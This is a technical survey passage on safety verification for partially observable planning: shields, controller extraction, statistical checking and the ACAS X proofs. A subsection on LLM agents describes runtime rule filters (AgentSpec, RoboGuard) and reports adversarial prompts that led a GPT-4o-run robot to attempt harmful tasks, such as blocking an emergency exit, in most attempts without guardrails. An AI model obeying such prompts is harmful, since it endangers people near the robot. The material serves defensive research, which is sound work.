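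| Hallway 1 | Reach A, avoid B | 180 | 0.02 s | 75 s | 0.254 |
| Hallway 1 | Reach C and stay | 180 | 0.02 s | 53 s | 0.707 |
| Rock Sample 4 × 4 | Good rock, then exit | 1,024 | 42 s | 79 s | 0.453 |
| Rock Sample 7 × 7 | Good rock, then exit | 3,136 | 105 s | 129 s | 0.180 |
| Rock Sample 7 × 7 | Good rock and stay | 2,352 | 0.2 s | 160 s | 0.003 |
| Grid 50 × 50 | Reach goal, avoid traps | 7,500 | 11 s | 82 s | 0.334 |
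| Grid 50 × 50 | Revisit goal forever, avoid traps | 5,000 | 2 s | 68 s | 0.530 |
| Grid 120 × 120 | Reach goal, avoid traps | 43,200 | 191 s | 183 s | 0.000 |
| Grid 120 × 120 | Revisit goal forever, avoid traps | 28,800 | 66 s | 184 s | 0.058 |

A third grid task, which requires the robot to avoid traps and to reach goal 1 whenever it has visited goal 2, scored 1.000 at every size with about a quarter of a second of search. It is much easier because a robot that avoids the traps can satisfy it by never visiting goal 2.

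The method can build its reward for models with tens of thousands of states, but at that size the search finds little or nothing to certify. A lower bound of 0.000 holds for every policy, and it does not show that the task is impossible, since the true best probability may be high.

Results on the two main grid tasks show that the search misses better policies. A run that visits the goal infinitely often also reaches it once. The policy that scored 0.530 on the recurrence task should therefore do at least as well on the easier reach task, where the search found a policy that scored only 0.334. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower score to the reach task's larger automaton, which has three states instead of two and so requires more simulations and a deeper search.

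The Rock Sample results also look low. Bouton and colleagues obtained a lower bound of 0.744, with a gap of 0.0002, in 0.4 seconds on a 4 × 4 version with two rocks. The two models have different sensors, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a point-based planner may be better for tasks that end. Zhou and colleagues compare their method with others only on the toy example.

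### Sampling first and checking afterwards

Because POMCP plans while the agent acts, there is no complete policy to check before deployment. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* presents a method called CPLUS that also uses a sampling planner, but turns its advice into a finite-state controller and checks that controller in advance. The specification is a probability threshold α for avoiding unsafe states. The method has four steps:

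1. Ask the planner, DESPOT, which action it would take after various histories, and store the answers in a table.
2. Build a controller from the table, merging histories that the answers so far do not distinguish. This step adapts L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning automata from queries.
3. Use Storm to compute the controller's exact probability of staying safe. If it exceeds α, return the controller.
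4. Otherwise, take a set of unsafe runs from Storm that together are probable enough to break the threshold. Find a point in one of them where the planner would have acted differently from the controller, add this to the table, and return to step 2. If there is no such point, report failure.

In the paper's example, a robot on a small grid sees only the colour of its cell, and each move succeeds with probability 0.9. The threshold for the probability of staying safe is 0.7. The first controller always moves right, and four successful moves take the robot off the grid with probability 0.9⁴ = 0.656, well above the 0.3 that the threshold allows. After one correction, the new controller moves right three times and then alternates between up and down. It stays safe with probability at least 0.9³ = 0.729, so Storm accepts it.

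Errors in the planner don't invalidate the certificate. For instance, DESPOT ran with a discount factor of 0.95, which distorts the value of long tasks, but Storm checks the controller without discounting. The method is guaranteed to finish if the planner's choices are equivalent to a finite-state controller whose value exceeds the threshold by a sufficient margin, but there is generally no way to know this in advance.

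Each tool had up to 600 seconds in the experiments. In the card game, a small deck has one card missing or duplicated, and the player draws cards until ready to guess which card. The hallway task requires 50 moves to the right and then one down.

| Benchmark | States | Threshold | CPLUS with DESPOT | PAYNT | Best value from Storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long hallway | 154 | 0.99 | 53 memory states, 139 s | No solution | 1.00 |
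| Missing card, 4 cards | 165 | 0.5 | 48 memory states, 12 s | 2 memory states, 0.2 s | 0.91 |
| Missing card, 5 cards | 306 | 0.5 | 118 memory states, 45 s | No solution | 0.85 |
| Duplicate card, 4 cards | 197 | 0.5 | 356 memory states, 225 s | No solution | 0.56 |
| Duplicate card, 5 cards | 356 | 0.5 | No solution | No solution | 0.51 |

CPLUS works better than PAYNT when a task needs many memory states, but it slows down when there are many different observations. On random 20 × 20 grids with a threshold of 0.5, CPLUS solved none of five instances, while PAYNT solved four in about 0.01 seconds each, with a single memory state. Storm explored between 3 and 18 million beliefs, but its lower bound was still 0 on all the grids.

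PAYNT or Storm also found a policy above the threshold on every benchmark that CPLUS solved. CPLUS's advantage over Storm is that its controllers are often much smaller than the set of beliefs Storm explores. On the four-card duplicate game, CPLUS needed 108 memory states when it used Storm's policy instead of DESPOT's advice, whereas Storm's own model had 2,526 beliefs. The paper recommends running several tools on the same problem, which is safe because a lower bound from any sound tool remains valid when the others fail.

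## Shields that restrict a learned policy

A shield is a runtime filter that blocks actions not shown to be safe and lets the learned policy choose among the rest. The methods so far search for a policy with provable properties, but a neural network is usually too large for such proofs, and it keeps changing while it learns. Shielding avoids analysing the network because the proof concerns only the filter and the model behind it. The proof therefore holds from the first random action of training and for any network trained later.

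Shields for POMDPs often work with belief supports. The designer computes a winning region, as described earlier for almost-sure reach-avoid, and the shield then assigns a set of allowed actions to each support. Carr and colleagues require that when the current support is in the winning region, every allowed action leads to a support in the region, whatever the agent observes next.

### One step of a shielded agent

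Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023), in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, give a small example. A robot crosses a grid of six by six cells, four of which contain obstacles. Each move takes it one cell in the chosen direction with probability 0.8 and two cells with probability 0.2, and its position sensor is noisy. The robot starts in the first cell of the top row, and the fifth cell of that row contains an obstacle. After one move east, a shielded agent does the following:

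1. It updates the support. Here the robot may be in cell two or cell three, and the sensor reading rules out neither.
2. It looks up the allowed actions. Another move east could end in cell three, four or five. Because of the obstacle in cell five, the resulting support is outside the winning region, and the shield blocks the move. It checks the other directions in the same way.
3. The learned policy chooses among the remaining actions. The robot moves, receives a new observation and returns to the first step.

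Before the sensor reading, the robot is in cell three with probability 0.2, so a second move east would hit the obstacle with probability 0.04. The shield would block the move at any nonzero probability, even one in a billion, so a sensor reading can change the result only by ruling out cell three completely.

### What obeying a shield guarantees

Carr and colleagues state that when a specification only requires avoiding unsafe states, every policy that obeys the shield is safe, because the agent never leaves the winning region. This holds even if the policy is untrained, badly trained or trained to look for the hazard.

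However, an avoid shield may block every action, and it may let the agent enter a dead end from which it can never reach its goal. Carr and colleagues therefore use reach-avoid shields, which keep the agent out of dead ends. From every support in the winning region, some sequence of allowed actions can still lead to the goal, but the shield cannot make the policy choose it. A policy that obeys the shield avoids the unsafe states and reaches the goal with probability one if it is also fair, meaning that it takes every allowed action infinitely often in any state it visits infinitely often.

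The condition matters in the version of the junction where one reading in a hundred is conclusive. Once a conclusive reading has placed the hazard on the left, the shield allows the robot to pass on the right or take another reading. A policy that always takes another reading obeys the shield but never passes. A policy that passes with probability 0.05 at each step is fair and passes after 20 steps on average.

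Policies usually explore during training, and a policy that gives every allowed action at least some fixed probability is fair. After training, designers often switch to a deterministic policy that takes the highest-rated action. The shield still guarantees safety after this change, but it may no longer guarantee that the agent reaches the goal.

Even a fair policy has no upper bound on the number of steps it may need. Carr and colleagues note that a designer who needs a bound can instead compute a shield for a finite horizon. All these results also assume that the model has the correct set of possible transitions and observations.

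### Learning with and without a shield

In experiments first published in 2022, Carr and colleagues combined shields with five then-standard deep reinforcement learning methods: DQN, double DQN, PPO, REINFORCE and a version of soft actor-critic. They tested the combinations in six grid worlds with hidden state and sparse rewards. In Obstacle, for example, a robot that is unsure of its position crosses a maze of traps, and in Refuel a rover must reach the far corner without running out of energy. The models had 37 to 5,976 states, and computing a shield took 2 to 167 seconds.

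The table shows how often agents trained with REINFORCE violated the specification. The counts are averages across the six domains for 5,000 episodes, with at most one violation per episode.

| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out | 27 | 5 |

Without a shield, 63 per cent of training episodes included a violation. The shielded agent had no violations, which follows from the theorem because the simulator and the shield had the same possible transitions. This result confirms that the software worked, but it is not evidence about a robot whose surroundings differ from its model.

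The last two rows show a different use of shields, as a temporary aid to learning. In these runs the agent trained with a shield for the first 1,000 episodes. An agent that suddenly lost the shield had never experienced the results of the blocked actions and had to learn to avoid them. In the gradual version, the probability that the shield was active fell slowly from one to zero, so the agent occasionally took a bad action and received the penalty. The count of 27 is low partly because the shield was still active some of the time. But the count of 5 after learning suggests that the agent had mostly learned to act as if it were still shielded, although it no longer had a guarantee.

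Shields also sped up learning in several domains. In Obstacle, an agent that acts at random hits a trap after about 12 steps on average. With a shield, it cannot hit a trap and reaches the exit after about 47 steps, so a learner sees successful runs from the start. Carr and colleagues also trained an unshielded agent whose input included the current support and the list of actions the shield would allow. A shielded agent that received only the ordinary observations did much better.

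In Evade, where the agent has to reach a door before a faster robot catches it, the shield helped only slightly. It seldom blocked anything, and the actions it did block carried only a very small risk of collision. A random agent reached the door in 8 per cent of runs with the shield and about 1 per cent without it. Blocking was still useful at one point, when the shield ruled out two directions and the agent scanned the grid instead, which reduced the number of places where the other robot might be.

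In Refuel, a shield made performance worse when episodes were short. The unshielded rover risked running out of energy and often reached the goal in under 13 steps. The shielded rover had to turn back and recharge whenever it might not have enough energy to reach the goal, and it could need several attempts. This disadvantage faded with longer episodes.

### A shield at the junction

With the original junction sensor, the support always stays {left, right}, so an avoid shield lets the robot take readings but never pass. Even when one side leads by ten and the probability that the hazard is on the other side is about three in a hundred million, the shield blocks both ways through. It also blocks a policy that waits for a lead of four, which would pass safely 99.9 per cent of the time without the shield.

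A reach-avoid shield doesn't help either, because {left, right} is outside the winning region. The shield allows no action there, so the robot is stuck before its first reading. The designer could let the robot move by leaving unlikely false readings out of the model, but the proof would then not cover runs where they occur.

The same thing happens in more realistic models. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, tested the support shield on four benchmarks:

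| Benchmark | States | Observations | Result with the support shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 82 | 82 | About 97 to 99% of runs safe, none stuck |
| TaxiNet (taxiing an aircraft by camera) | 16 | 16 | No winning support, so almost all runs stuck at once |
| Obstacle | 50 | 3 | 98 to 99% of runs stuck, 1 to 2% failed |
| Refuel | 344 | 29 | Too many supports to compute a shield |

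In CartPole, a single observation almost identifies the state, so supports stay small. TaxiNet also has as many observations as states, but its neural network misidentifies the state so often that no support is winning. The few failures in Obstacle are consistent with the theorem, because the shield used estimated observation probabilities and the tests drew theirs from a range around those estimates.

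Scarbro and Mangal propose a competing shield based on probabilities. They made Refuel harder by hiding whether the rover still has fuel. A trained agent had solved the original almost perfectly, leaving little for any shield to improve. Their benchmarks are therefore less favourable to support shields than the 2022 benchmarks. TaxiNet is the most informative of their four benchmarks because its error rates come from a real perception system.

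### Splitting a large model

To keep the number of supports manageable, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, compute shields for parts of the model separately:

1. Divide the states into parts, such as the four quadrants of a grid.
2. Add to each part the states that the agent can reach from it in one step, and treat these as end points.
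3. Compute a separate shield for each part. These computations can run in parallel.
4. At runtime, pass each shield the portion of the support that lies in its part, and allow only the actions that all the shields allow.

They prove that the combined shield never lets the agent reach an unsafe state, but the agent can still get stuck. If the robot may be in either of two quadrants, one quadrant's shield might allow only a move east and the other's only a move south, which leaves no action that both allow. For reach-avoid, they give a procedure but no corresponding theorem. When a part does not contain the goal, the procedure uses the border of the next part on the way to the goal as a substitute target.

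Sheng and colleagues had already used a similar division, in which each part is a room of their grid. They start from the room that contains the goal and work backwards. They make a cell on the border of the next room a target only if it is in that room's winning region, so the robot does not aim for an entrance from which it cannot safely continue.

The table gives some of the computing times for the 2025 method. The time limit was 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

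| Model | States in full model | Time for single shield | States in submodel | Time for combined shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 6 × 6 | 37 | 1 s | 26 | 2 s |
| Obstacle, 16 × 16 | 257 | 6,314 s | 101 | 1,504 s |
| Refuel, 16 × 16 | 4,609 | Over the limit | 1,235 | 860 s |
| Evade, 8 × 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 2,501 | 213 s |
| Intercept, 16 × 16 | 49,235 | Over the limit | 10,032 | 4,601 s |

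The paper claims to increase the size of model that a shield can handle by two orders of magnitude, but these results do not support such a large figure. The largest model with a stated size has 49,235 states, about five times as many as the largest for which a single shield was feasible. The combined method also handled a 16 × 16 version of Evade, which may be larger, but the software could not build its full model in time.

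Agents trained with the combined shield had no violations. During learning, they succeeded in 75 per cent of runs, compared with 90 per cent for agents with a single shield and 25 per cent for agents with no shield. After learning, both kinds of shielded agent succeeded in 95 per cent of runs and the unshielded agent in 40 per cent. The violation counts for the unshielded agent are probably not new measurements, because they are identical to those from 2022 even though the new experiments used four domains instead of six. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu chose all the divisions by hand, but they suggest that an algorithm could look for groups of states with few transitions between them.

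### Shields for planning during operation

A shield can also restrict a planner that searches for each action while the robot is running. Sheng and colleagues add winning regions to POMCP, the Monte Carlo tree search that Zhou and colleagues also adapted. In one version, the planner removes blocked actions before each search begins. This protects the robot's next move, but the search may still simulate unsafe moves further ahead and so misjudge how good an action is. A second version checks every simulated move and cuts off the branch when a move leaves the winning region. This second version generally earned higher returns, and neither version noticeably slowed the planner.

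POMCP represents the belief by a sample of possible states, called particles, and the sample can miss a state that matters. If the robot is in a dangerous position with probability 0.001, a sample of 1,000 particles has a 37 per cent chance of missing it. The shield would then check a support that is too small and might allow an unsafe action. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend a sufficiently large sample. Computing the exact support, as Zhou and colleagues do, removes the risk but requires a list of the possible transitions rather than just a simulator.

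A precomputed winning region is of limited use among pedestrians or other robots whose movements nobody can model in advance. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses statistical predictions of the other agents' positions to compute new winning regions at every step, for a fixed number of steps ahead.

More recent work on planning with temporal logic guides the search instead of filtering actions. *REBA* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) plans for robots with continuous positions. When the belief is concentrated around one position, the planner uses that position as a node in a small map. It then computes which action at each node best serves the specification and gives that action a bonus in the tree search. The bonus fades as the search continues and never rules out any action, so REBA is not a shield.

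REBA completed its task in 19 of 20 runs in each of three scenarios, against 18, 16 and 15 for the best competing online planner. With so few runs, these differences could be due to chance. The paper also proves a lower bound on the satisfaction probability under several conditions. Estimates of the bound's worst-case value for the three scenarios were between 0.35 and 0.62, far below the measured 95 per cent. Where observations stay ambiguous, the planner adds no nodes and works like an ordinary tree search. A concentrated belief is a weaker requirement than certainty, so a junction robot with a large enough lead would count as knowing where the hazard is. A support shield never accepts such a lead as knowledge.

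### Runtime rules for language-model agents

Agents based on large language models act by calling tools, for example to run code, transfer money or move a robot. Developers have begun to filter these calls at runtime as well. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for writing the filtering rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response. In one rule, the trigger is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient is outside the user's family, and the response is to ask the user to confirm. Other responses are to stop the agent, carry out a predefined action or have the language model reconsider.

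In tests, the rules stopped over 90 per cent of unsafe code runs. They also prevented every hazardous task given to an agent controlling a robot arm, across ten categories of hazard, but the agent's success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. Wang and colleagues wrote these rules by hand from descriptions of the risks being tested, so the results mainly show that rules work against anticipated dangers. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote rules for the robot arm from a few examples, those rules caught 71 per cent of hazardous cases.

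A rule can also concern the order of actions, such as "delete no files until the user has confirmed". An automaton for this rule starts in the state "not confirmed" and moves to "confirmed" when the user confirms. The filter blocks deletions in the first state and allows them in the second. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) formally defines the enforcement of temporal rules and proves properties of it by induction on the steps of a run.

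Such a filter needs no model of the world, because it observes every event that the automaton reads. At the junction, a program can enforce "do not pass until one side leads by three readings" by counting the readings. Enforcing "do not meet the hazard" does require a model of how the readings relate to the hazard's position, because the filter observes the command to pass but not the hazard. The rules for the robot arm have the same limitation. One of them stops the agent from pouring water onto anything that is not on a list of things that may get wet. It can reliably block the command to pour onto a laptop, but not a spill that reaches a laptop the agent has failed to notice.

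*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, a system for robots controlled by language models. RoboGuard uses a world model and general rules supplied by the operator, such as not harming anyone. A separate language model, which receives no messages from the user, reads these rules and the robot's current map and writes LTL formulas about specific actions and places. A conventional algorithm then turns the formulas into an automaton, checks the planned actions against it and replaces any plan that fails.

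Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the resulting plan always satisfies the formulas, whatever the robot's language model proposed. In simulation, they used adversarial prompts to try to make a robot run by GPT-4o, a 2024 model, carry out harmful tasks such as blocking an emergency exit. The robot complied in 92.3 per cent of attempts without RoboGuard and 2.3 per cent with it. With RoboGuard, the robot still completed all the safe tasks. Attackers with full access to the system's internal state succeeded 5.2 per cent of the time.

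The remaining failures came from missing or wrong formulas, for instance when the language model did not recognise that a hammer could be a weapon. The formulas also depend on the map. In one test, the researchers told a robot with an empty map to find a person and collide with them. RoboGuard had no constraint at first, so it let the robot explore. When the person appeared on the map, RoboGuard generated a constraint and stopped the robot from approaching. If the cameras had missed the person, RoboGuard would not have generated that constraint, and a plan that led to a collision could have satisfied every formula.

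## Checking a policy after it has been learned

A designer can train a policy without restrictions and check it afterwards, instead of using a shield to restrict the agent's actions while it runs. If the policy is a finite-state controller, it forms a Markov chain with the POMDP, and a model checker can compute from this chain the exact probability that the policy satisfies its specification. The model checker can also compute other quantities, such as the average number of steps the policy needs.

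A recurrent network's hidden state has far too many possible values to check one by one. The designer can instead replace the network with a small controller that imitates it, simulate the network many times, or analyse the network's equations.

### Extracting a controller from a recurrent network

Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2021), in *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, combine training, extraction and checking in a loop:

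1. Train the network. An algorithm computes a policy for an agent that sees the full state. Runs of this policy provide sequences of observations and actions, and the network learns to predict the actions from the observations.
2. Extract a controller. A small added network compresses the hidden state into B numbers and rounds each to −1, 0 or 1, so the memory has at most 3ᴮ values. Simulated runs then show which memory value follows each combination of memory value, action and observation.
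3. Check the controller. A model checker computes its satisfaction probability in the POMDP. If this is high enough, the loop ends.
4. Otherwise, find the combinations of state and memory value from which the controller does badly, and measure how random its choices are there.
5. If the choices are nearly random, the network has probably not seen enough similar cases, so retrain it on new runs that start from those states. If the choices are definite, increase B to give the controller more memory. Then return to step 2.

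In a small example, the agent starts in one of three states that look alike and must reach a target with probability at least 0.9. The first controller has one memory state and always moves up, which succeeds with probability 1/3. Because this controller never chooses randomly, the method adds memory. A controller that alternates between up and down then meets the requirement.

At the junction, B must be at least two to store the five memory states needed to wait for a lead of three. The training data would be a bigger problem, because an agent that sees the hazard passes on the free side at once, so the first training runs would contain no examples of reading the sensor for the network to imitate. Carr and colleagues acknowledge that their data source ignores partial observability, but use it because it gives a reasonable first policy with little computation. The rest of the loop would also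 work with a network trained by reinforcement learning.

In the largest solved case, a robot crosses a 30 × 30 grid with fixed obstacles and one obstacle that moves at random. The model has about 4.05 million states, and after 17 hours of computing, the extracted controller satisfied its specification with probability 0.97. A 40 × 40 grid exceeded the 28-hour time limit. PRISM-POMDP, a solver that does not use neural networks, ran out of memory on a version with 2,725 states. On a version with 1,088 states, PRISM-POMDP reached a probability of 0.93 and the extracted controller reached 0.92.

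### What the certificate covers

The certificate applies only to the extracted controller, and Carr and colleagues state that the guarantees do not carry over directly to the network. Rounding can merge histories that the network treats differently, and the simulated runs may miss some of the network's behaviour. The simplest solution is to deploy the controller instead of the network.

A designer who wants to keep the network must bound how often it disagrees with the controller. If the two choose different actions with probability at most ε after any history, their satisfaction probabilities differ by at most T · ε over a task of T steps. With ε = 0.001 and a 30-step task, a certificate of 0.97 for the controller would guarantee at least 0.94 for the network. But simulation can only estimate ε for typical histories, and proving a bound for all histories requires analyzing the network itself.

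*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports both values. Its networks learn by reinforcement learning, without access to the hidden state. The paper uses two methods to extract a finite-state controller from a network. One merges histories after which the network behaves similarly, and the other trains a second network whose memory can take only a fixed number of values. The table shows results for the second method, whose controllers had three memory states, and for Storm combined with PAYNT. All values are probabilities of reaching a target.

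| Model | States | Network (simulated) | Extracted controller (verified) | Storm with PAYNT (verified) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 130,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Evade | 314,000 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Drone | 520,000 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.40 |

The controllers perform almost as well as the networks. The network values are less certain because each comes from 512 simulated runs per trained network, which gives a margin of about ±0.04 for a value of 0.61. On a smaller rock-sampling task with 11,000 states, the combination of Storm and PAYNT did better than both the networks and the controllers.

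The same work verified single controllers for whole families of models. The family with the largest models had 400 members with up to 262,000 states each, and the verified value holds for the worst of them. In another family, the gap between the network and the controller widened as the network improved. The gap disappeared when the researchers removed the limit on memory values, so the controller had previously had too little memory to copy the network.

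The paper claims to handle larger models than the 2021 method did, but its largest single model has about an eighth as many states as the largest in the 2021 work. The tasks and time limits differed, and the researchers could not get the older software to run, so there is no direct comparison.

### Checking by simulation

Statistical model checking estimates a policy's satisfaction probability from simulated runs. If the runs are independent, Hoeffding's inequality gives the number needed for an error of at most ε with confidence 1 − δ:

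n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of at most 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, the designer needs 18,445 simulated runs. This number does not depend on the size of the model or the network, and the runs require only a simulator, not a list of transition probabilities.

The number of runs needed rises quickly with precision. If a junction robot waits for a lead of three, it passes safely with probability 0.9945. Showing that this probability exceeds 0.99 with this method requires an error below 0.0045, which takes about 91,000 runs. An exact test for rare failures could often show it with about 1,300 runs. However, no test can improve on the 3/n bound when all n runs succeed.

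Simulated runs are also finite, so they cannot show that a robot will keep returning to its dock forever. To check such a requirement, the designer needs either an argument about the endless part of the run or a Markov chain.

The confidence bound covers only the conditions sampled, such as a sensor accuracy of 0.85, as with physical tests. A Markov chain also describes only one model, but a model checker can recompute the exact answer for each new accuracy. The chain also includes runs too rare to appear in a sample.

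### Analysing the network itself

Other tools work on the network's equations. Most of them check one decision at a time, according to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026). The designer specifies a set of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs. For example, the network must not choose "forward" when a robot's laser scanner detects an obstacle straight ahead, even if noise alters the reading by up to a given margin. The tool either searches for an input that breaks the rule or computes bounds on the outputs for the whole set of inputs at once. Computing an exact answer is NP-hard, and quick bounds may be too loose to show whether the rule holds.

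A network can pass every single-step check and still cause a collision, because small errors add up over many steps. Marzari and colleagues classify only three of the methods they compare as covering more than one step. They do not count the extraction method among them, although it checks whole runs.

Recurrent networks add another difficulty, because each decision also depends on the hidden state. Suppose a tool checks whether the junction robot ever passes on the left immediately after a reading for left. A robot that waits for a lead of three never does this. But if the tool allows every hidden state, one of those states will represent a lead of ten for right. A reading for left reduces that lead to nine, and the robot passes on the left. The tool then reports a violation that can never occur, because the robot passes as soon as the lead reaches three.

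Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, try to exclude impossible memories, meaning hidden states that cannot occur in a given situation. They record the hidden states that occur during training and use them to train a classifier to recognise the possible ones. They then generate random hidden states, keep those that the classifier accepts, and count how often the network chooses an undesired action. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error in this estimate, with an allowance for the classifier's mistakes.

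| Task | Recurrent units | Estimated violations | Error at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 4 × 4 grid | 4 | 1.4% | ±1.0 points |
| Navigation, 8 × 8 grid | 8 | 13.4% | ±1.1 points |
| Navigation, 16 × 16 grid | 12 | 0.8% | ±2.6 points |
| Two agents pushing a box, 20 × 20 grid | 32 | 1.7% | ±2.1 points |

The classifier makes a large difference. Without it, the estimate for the smallest grid was 24 per cent, but the exact value is 1.4 per cent. An exact method took over 17 minutes on the 8 × 8 grid and did not finish the 16 × 16 grid in 45 minutes, while sampling took a fraction of a second once the classifier was ready.

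These percentages give the share of possible hidden states that lead to a bad action, not the collision rate. A state that occurs once in a million runs counts as much as one that occurs in every run. For the two largest tasks, the error exceeds the estimate, so the results are compatible with no violations. Marzari and Marchesini also acknowledge that their certificates depend on how well training covered the possible histories. If a history never arose in training, the classifier may reject its hidden state, leaving the network's response to it untested. The method is also unsuitable for very rare failures, because reducing the error to one in a million would take about 2.6 trillion samples.

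In the cases verified in 2026, extraction gives exact probabilities for models with hundreds of thousands of states, but these probabilities apply to a controller substituted for the trained network. Direct analysis examines the trained network itself, one decision at a time, and only for networks with a few dozen recurrent units.

### ACAS X: from a theorem to a table

ACAS X is a collision-avoidance system for aircraft developed under the US Federal Aviation Administration. It advises pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed, and is designed to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

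The ACAS X policy is a large table of scores. The developers modelled an encounter between two aircraft as an MDP, with probabilities for how each might climb, descend or turn, and computed the scores by dynamic programming. They gave near collisions a large negative value, and advisories a small negative value so that the system does not disturb pilots without good reason. In flight, ACAS X estimates the current state from its sensors, interpolates between table entries and chooses the advisory with the best score.

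The MDP treats the state as known, and uncertainty enters only through the estimates used in flight. Planning this way gives no value to actions that gather information. This would be a serious flaw at the junction, because the robot would never take a reading. It matters less for ACAS X, whose sensors track the other aircraft whatever the pilot does.

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, analysed a development version called run 13. For each advisory they derived a safe region, which contains relative positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advisory will avoid a near collision. Using the theorem prover KeYmaera, they proved that no near collision can occur if the system only ever issues an advisory inside its safe region. The proof covers the continuous motion of the aircraft and makes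 several assumptions:

- the system knows all positions and speeds exactly;
- the other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed;
- the pilot's own aircraft does not turn or change its horizontal speed;
- the pilot responds within a set time and with at least a set vertical acceleration.

The theorem reduces a question about all future movements to a calculation about the current state. Jeannin and colleagues could therefore check the advisory at each of the table's 648,591,384,375 points. They counted a point as a counterexample if it was outside the safe region for the table's advisory and another advisory would have been safe.

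Counterexamples made up 2.3 per cent of points if pilots took three seconds to respond and 2.4 per cent if they responded at once. At some of the remaining points, no advisory could guarantee safety. The percentages are shares of table entries, including those for very unusual encounters, so they are not probabilities of a collision in flight.

In one counterexample, the pilot's aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. Another aircraft, 4,000 feet away horizontally and 1,200 feet higher, is descending at the same rate. Without an advisory, they would pass through the same altitude after about 12 seconds, while still far apart horizontally. But the table advises the pilot not to climb. The pilot levels off, and the other aircraft descends into a near collision about 20 seconds after the advisory. The main cause was an inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet horizontally,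 which the developers then began to improve.

Many counterexamples were false alarms, because the first analysis required each advisory to be safe even if the pilot followed it forever. ACAS X can strengthen or reverse an advisory later. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) proves a second theorem that allows for such corrections. The number of counterexamples fell from about 15 billion to between 32 and 899 million, depending on the assumptions about the pilot, or at most 0.14 per cent of the table.

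Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a thorough test of the table, not a verification. The system interpolates between table points, which can select an advisory that is not the best at any neighbouring point. The theorem also assumes that the state is known exactly. It does not apply if the estimated position is inside the safe region but the true position is just outside it. A designer could require the advisory to be safe for every state compatible with the sensor data, as a support shield does, but fewer advisories would then qualify.

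### Neural versions and later work

The same safe regions can be used to check a neural network that replaces the table. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) examined networks with six hidden layers of 45 neurons each that choose among nine advisories. The analysis was exhaustive for encounters in which the other aircraft flies level. It found an unsafe case in which a network issues an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, then reverses it to an advisory to descend at least that fast.

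This approach avoids the main weakness of single-decision checks. For each decision, the tool checks whether the advisory is in its safe region, and the theorem extends the result to the rest of the encounter. The networks also have no hidden memory to analyse. However, the guarantee assumes that their inputs describe the true positions and speeds.

Later proofs relax some of the original assumptions. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) models the encounter as a game, so the other aircraft can make its own decisions. The original theorem is also a test case in *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), which shows how a proof for one formulation of a model can carry over to another.

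The safe regions do not depend on any particular table, so they also apply to later versions of ACAS X. But the counterexample figures describe only run 13, so engineers would have to repeat the comparison for a revised table. In the 2016 study, the comparison took about eight days on 480 processor cores.

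## What a proof is worth when the model is approximate

The ACAS X theorem holds only if the system knows every position exactly and the other aircraft flies straight. Every certificate has a condition of this kind. If the true system lies in a certain set of models, the policy meets its specification with at least a certain probability. For a policy π, a formula φ and an uncertainty set 𝓜, a certificate at level p states that

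Pr(φ | M, π) ≥ p for every model M in 𝓜

When designers analyse a single model, the set has one member, and the real system almost certainly differs from it. No sensor is right exactly 85 per cent of the time. A larger set makes the condition easier to believe, but the worst model in the set determines p. At the junction, the trade-off looks like this:

| Assumed accuracy of the sensor | Guarantee with a lead of three | Guarantee with a lead of four |
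|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.85 | 0.9945 | 0.9990 |
| At least 0.80 | 0.985 | 0.996 |
| At least 0.70 | 0.927 | 0.967 |

### Which guarantees survive which errors

Some guarantees do not depend on the model's probabilities. Carr and colleagues sort model errors by whether the model contains the right transitions, and prove which shields remain valid under each kind of error. The same distinctions apply to the winning regions used to build the shields.

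Almost-sure reach-avoid results still hold when the model's probabilities are wrong, provided the model allows exactly the transitions and observations that can really occur. This is because a winning region depends only on belief supports. Suppose the designers believe that one sensor reading in 100 is conclusive, but the true figure is one in 10,000. A robot that waits for such a reading still passes safely with probability one, but it needs 10,000 readings on average instead of 100, which makes it nearly useless. For an individual policy, the result requires finite memory, because the policy and the model then form a finite Markov chain, and whether such a chain almost surely reaches the exit depends only on which transitions are possible.

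If the model also contains transitions that never occur in reality, avoidance results still hold, as they do for any conservative model. (One sentence in the paper states this condition backwards, but the formal definition is correct.) Reaching the goal is no longer guaranteed. If the real sensor never gives a conclusive reading, the robot that waits for one avoids the hazard but never reaches the goal.

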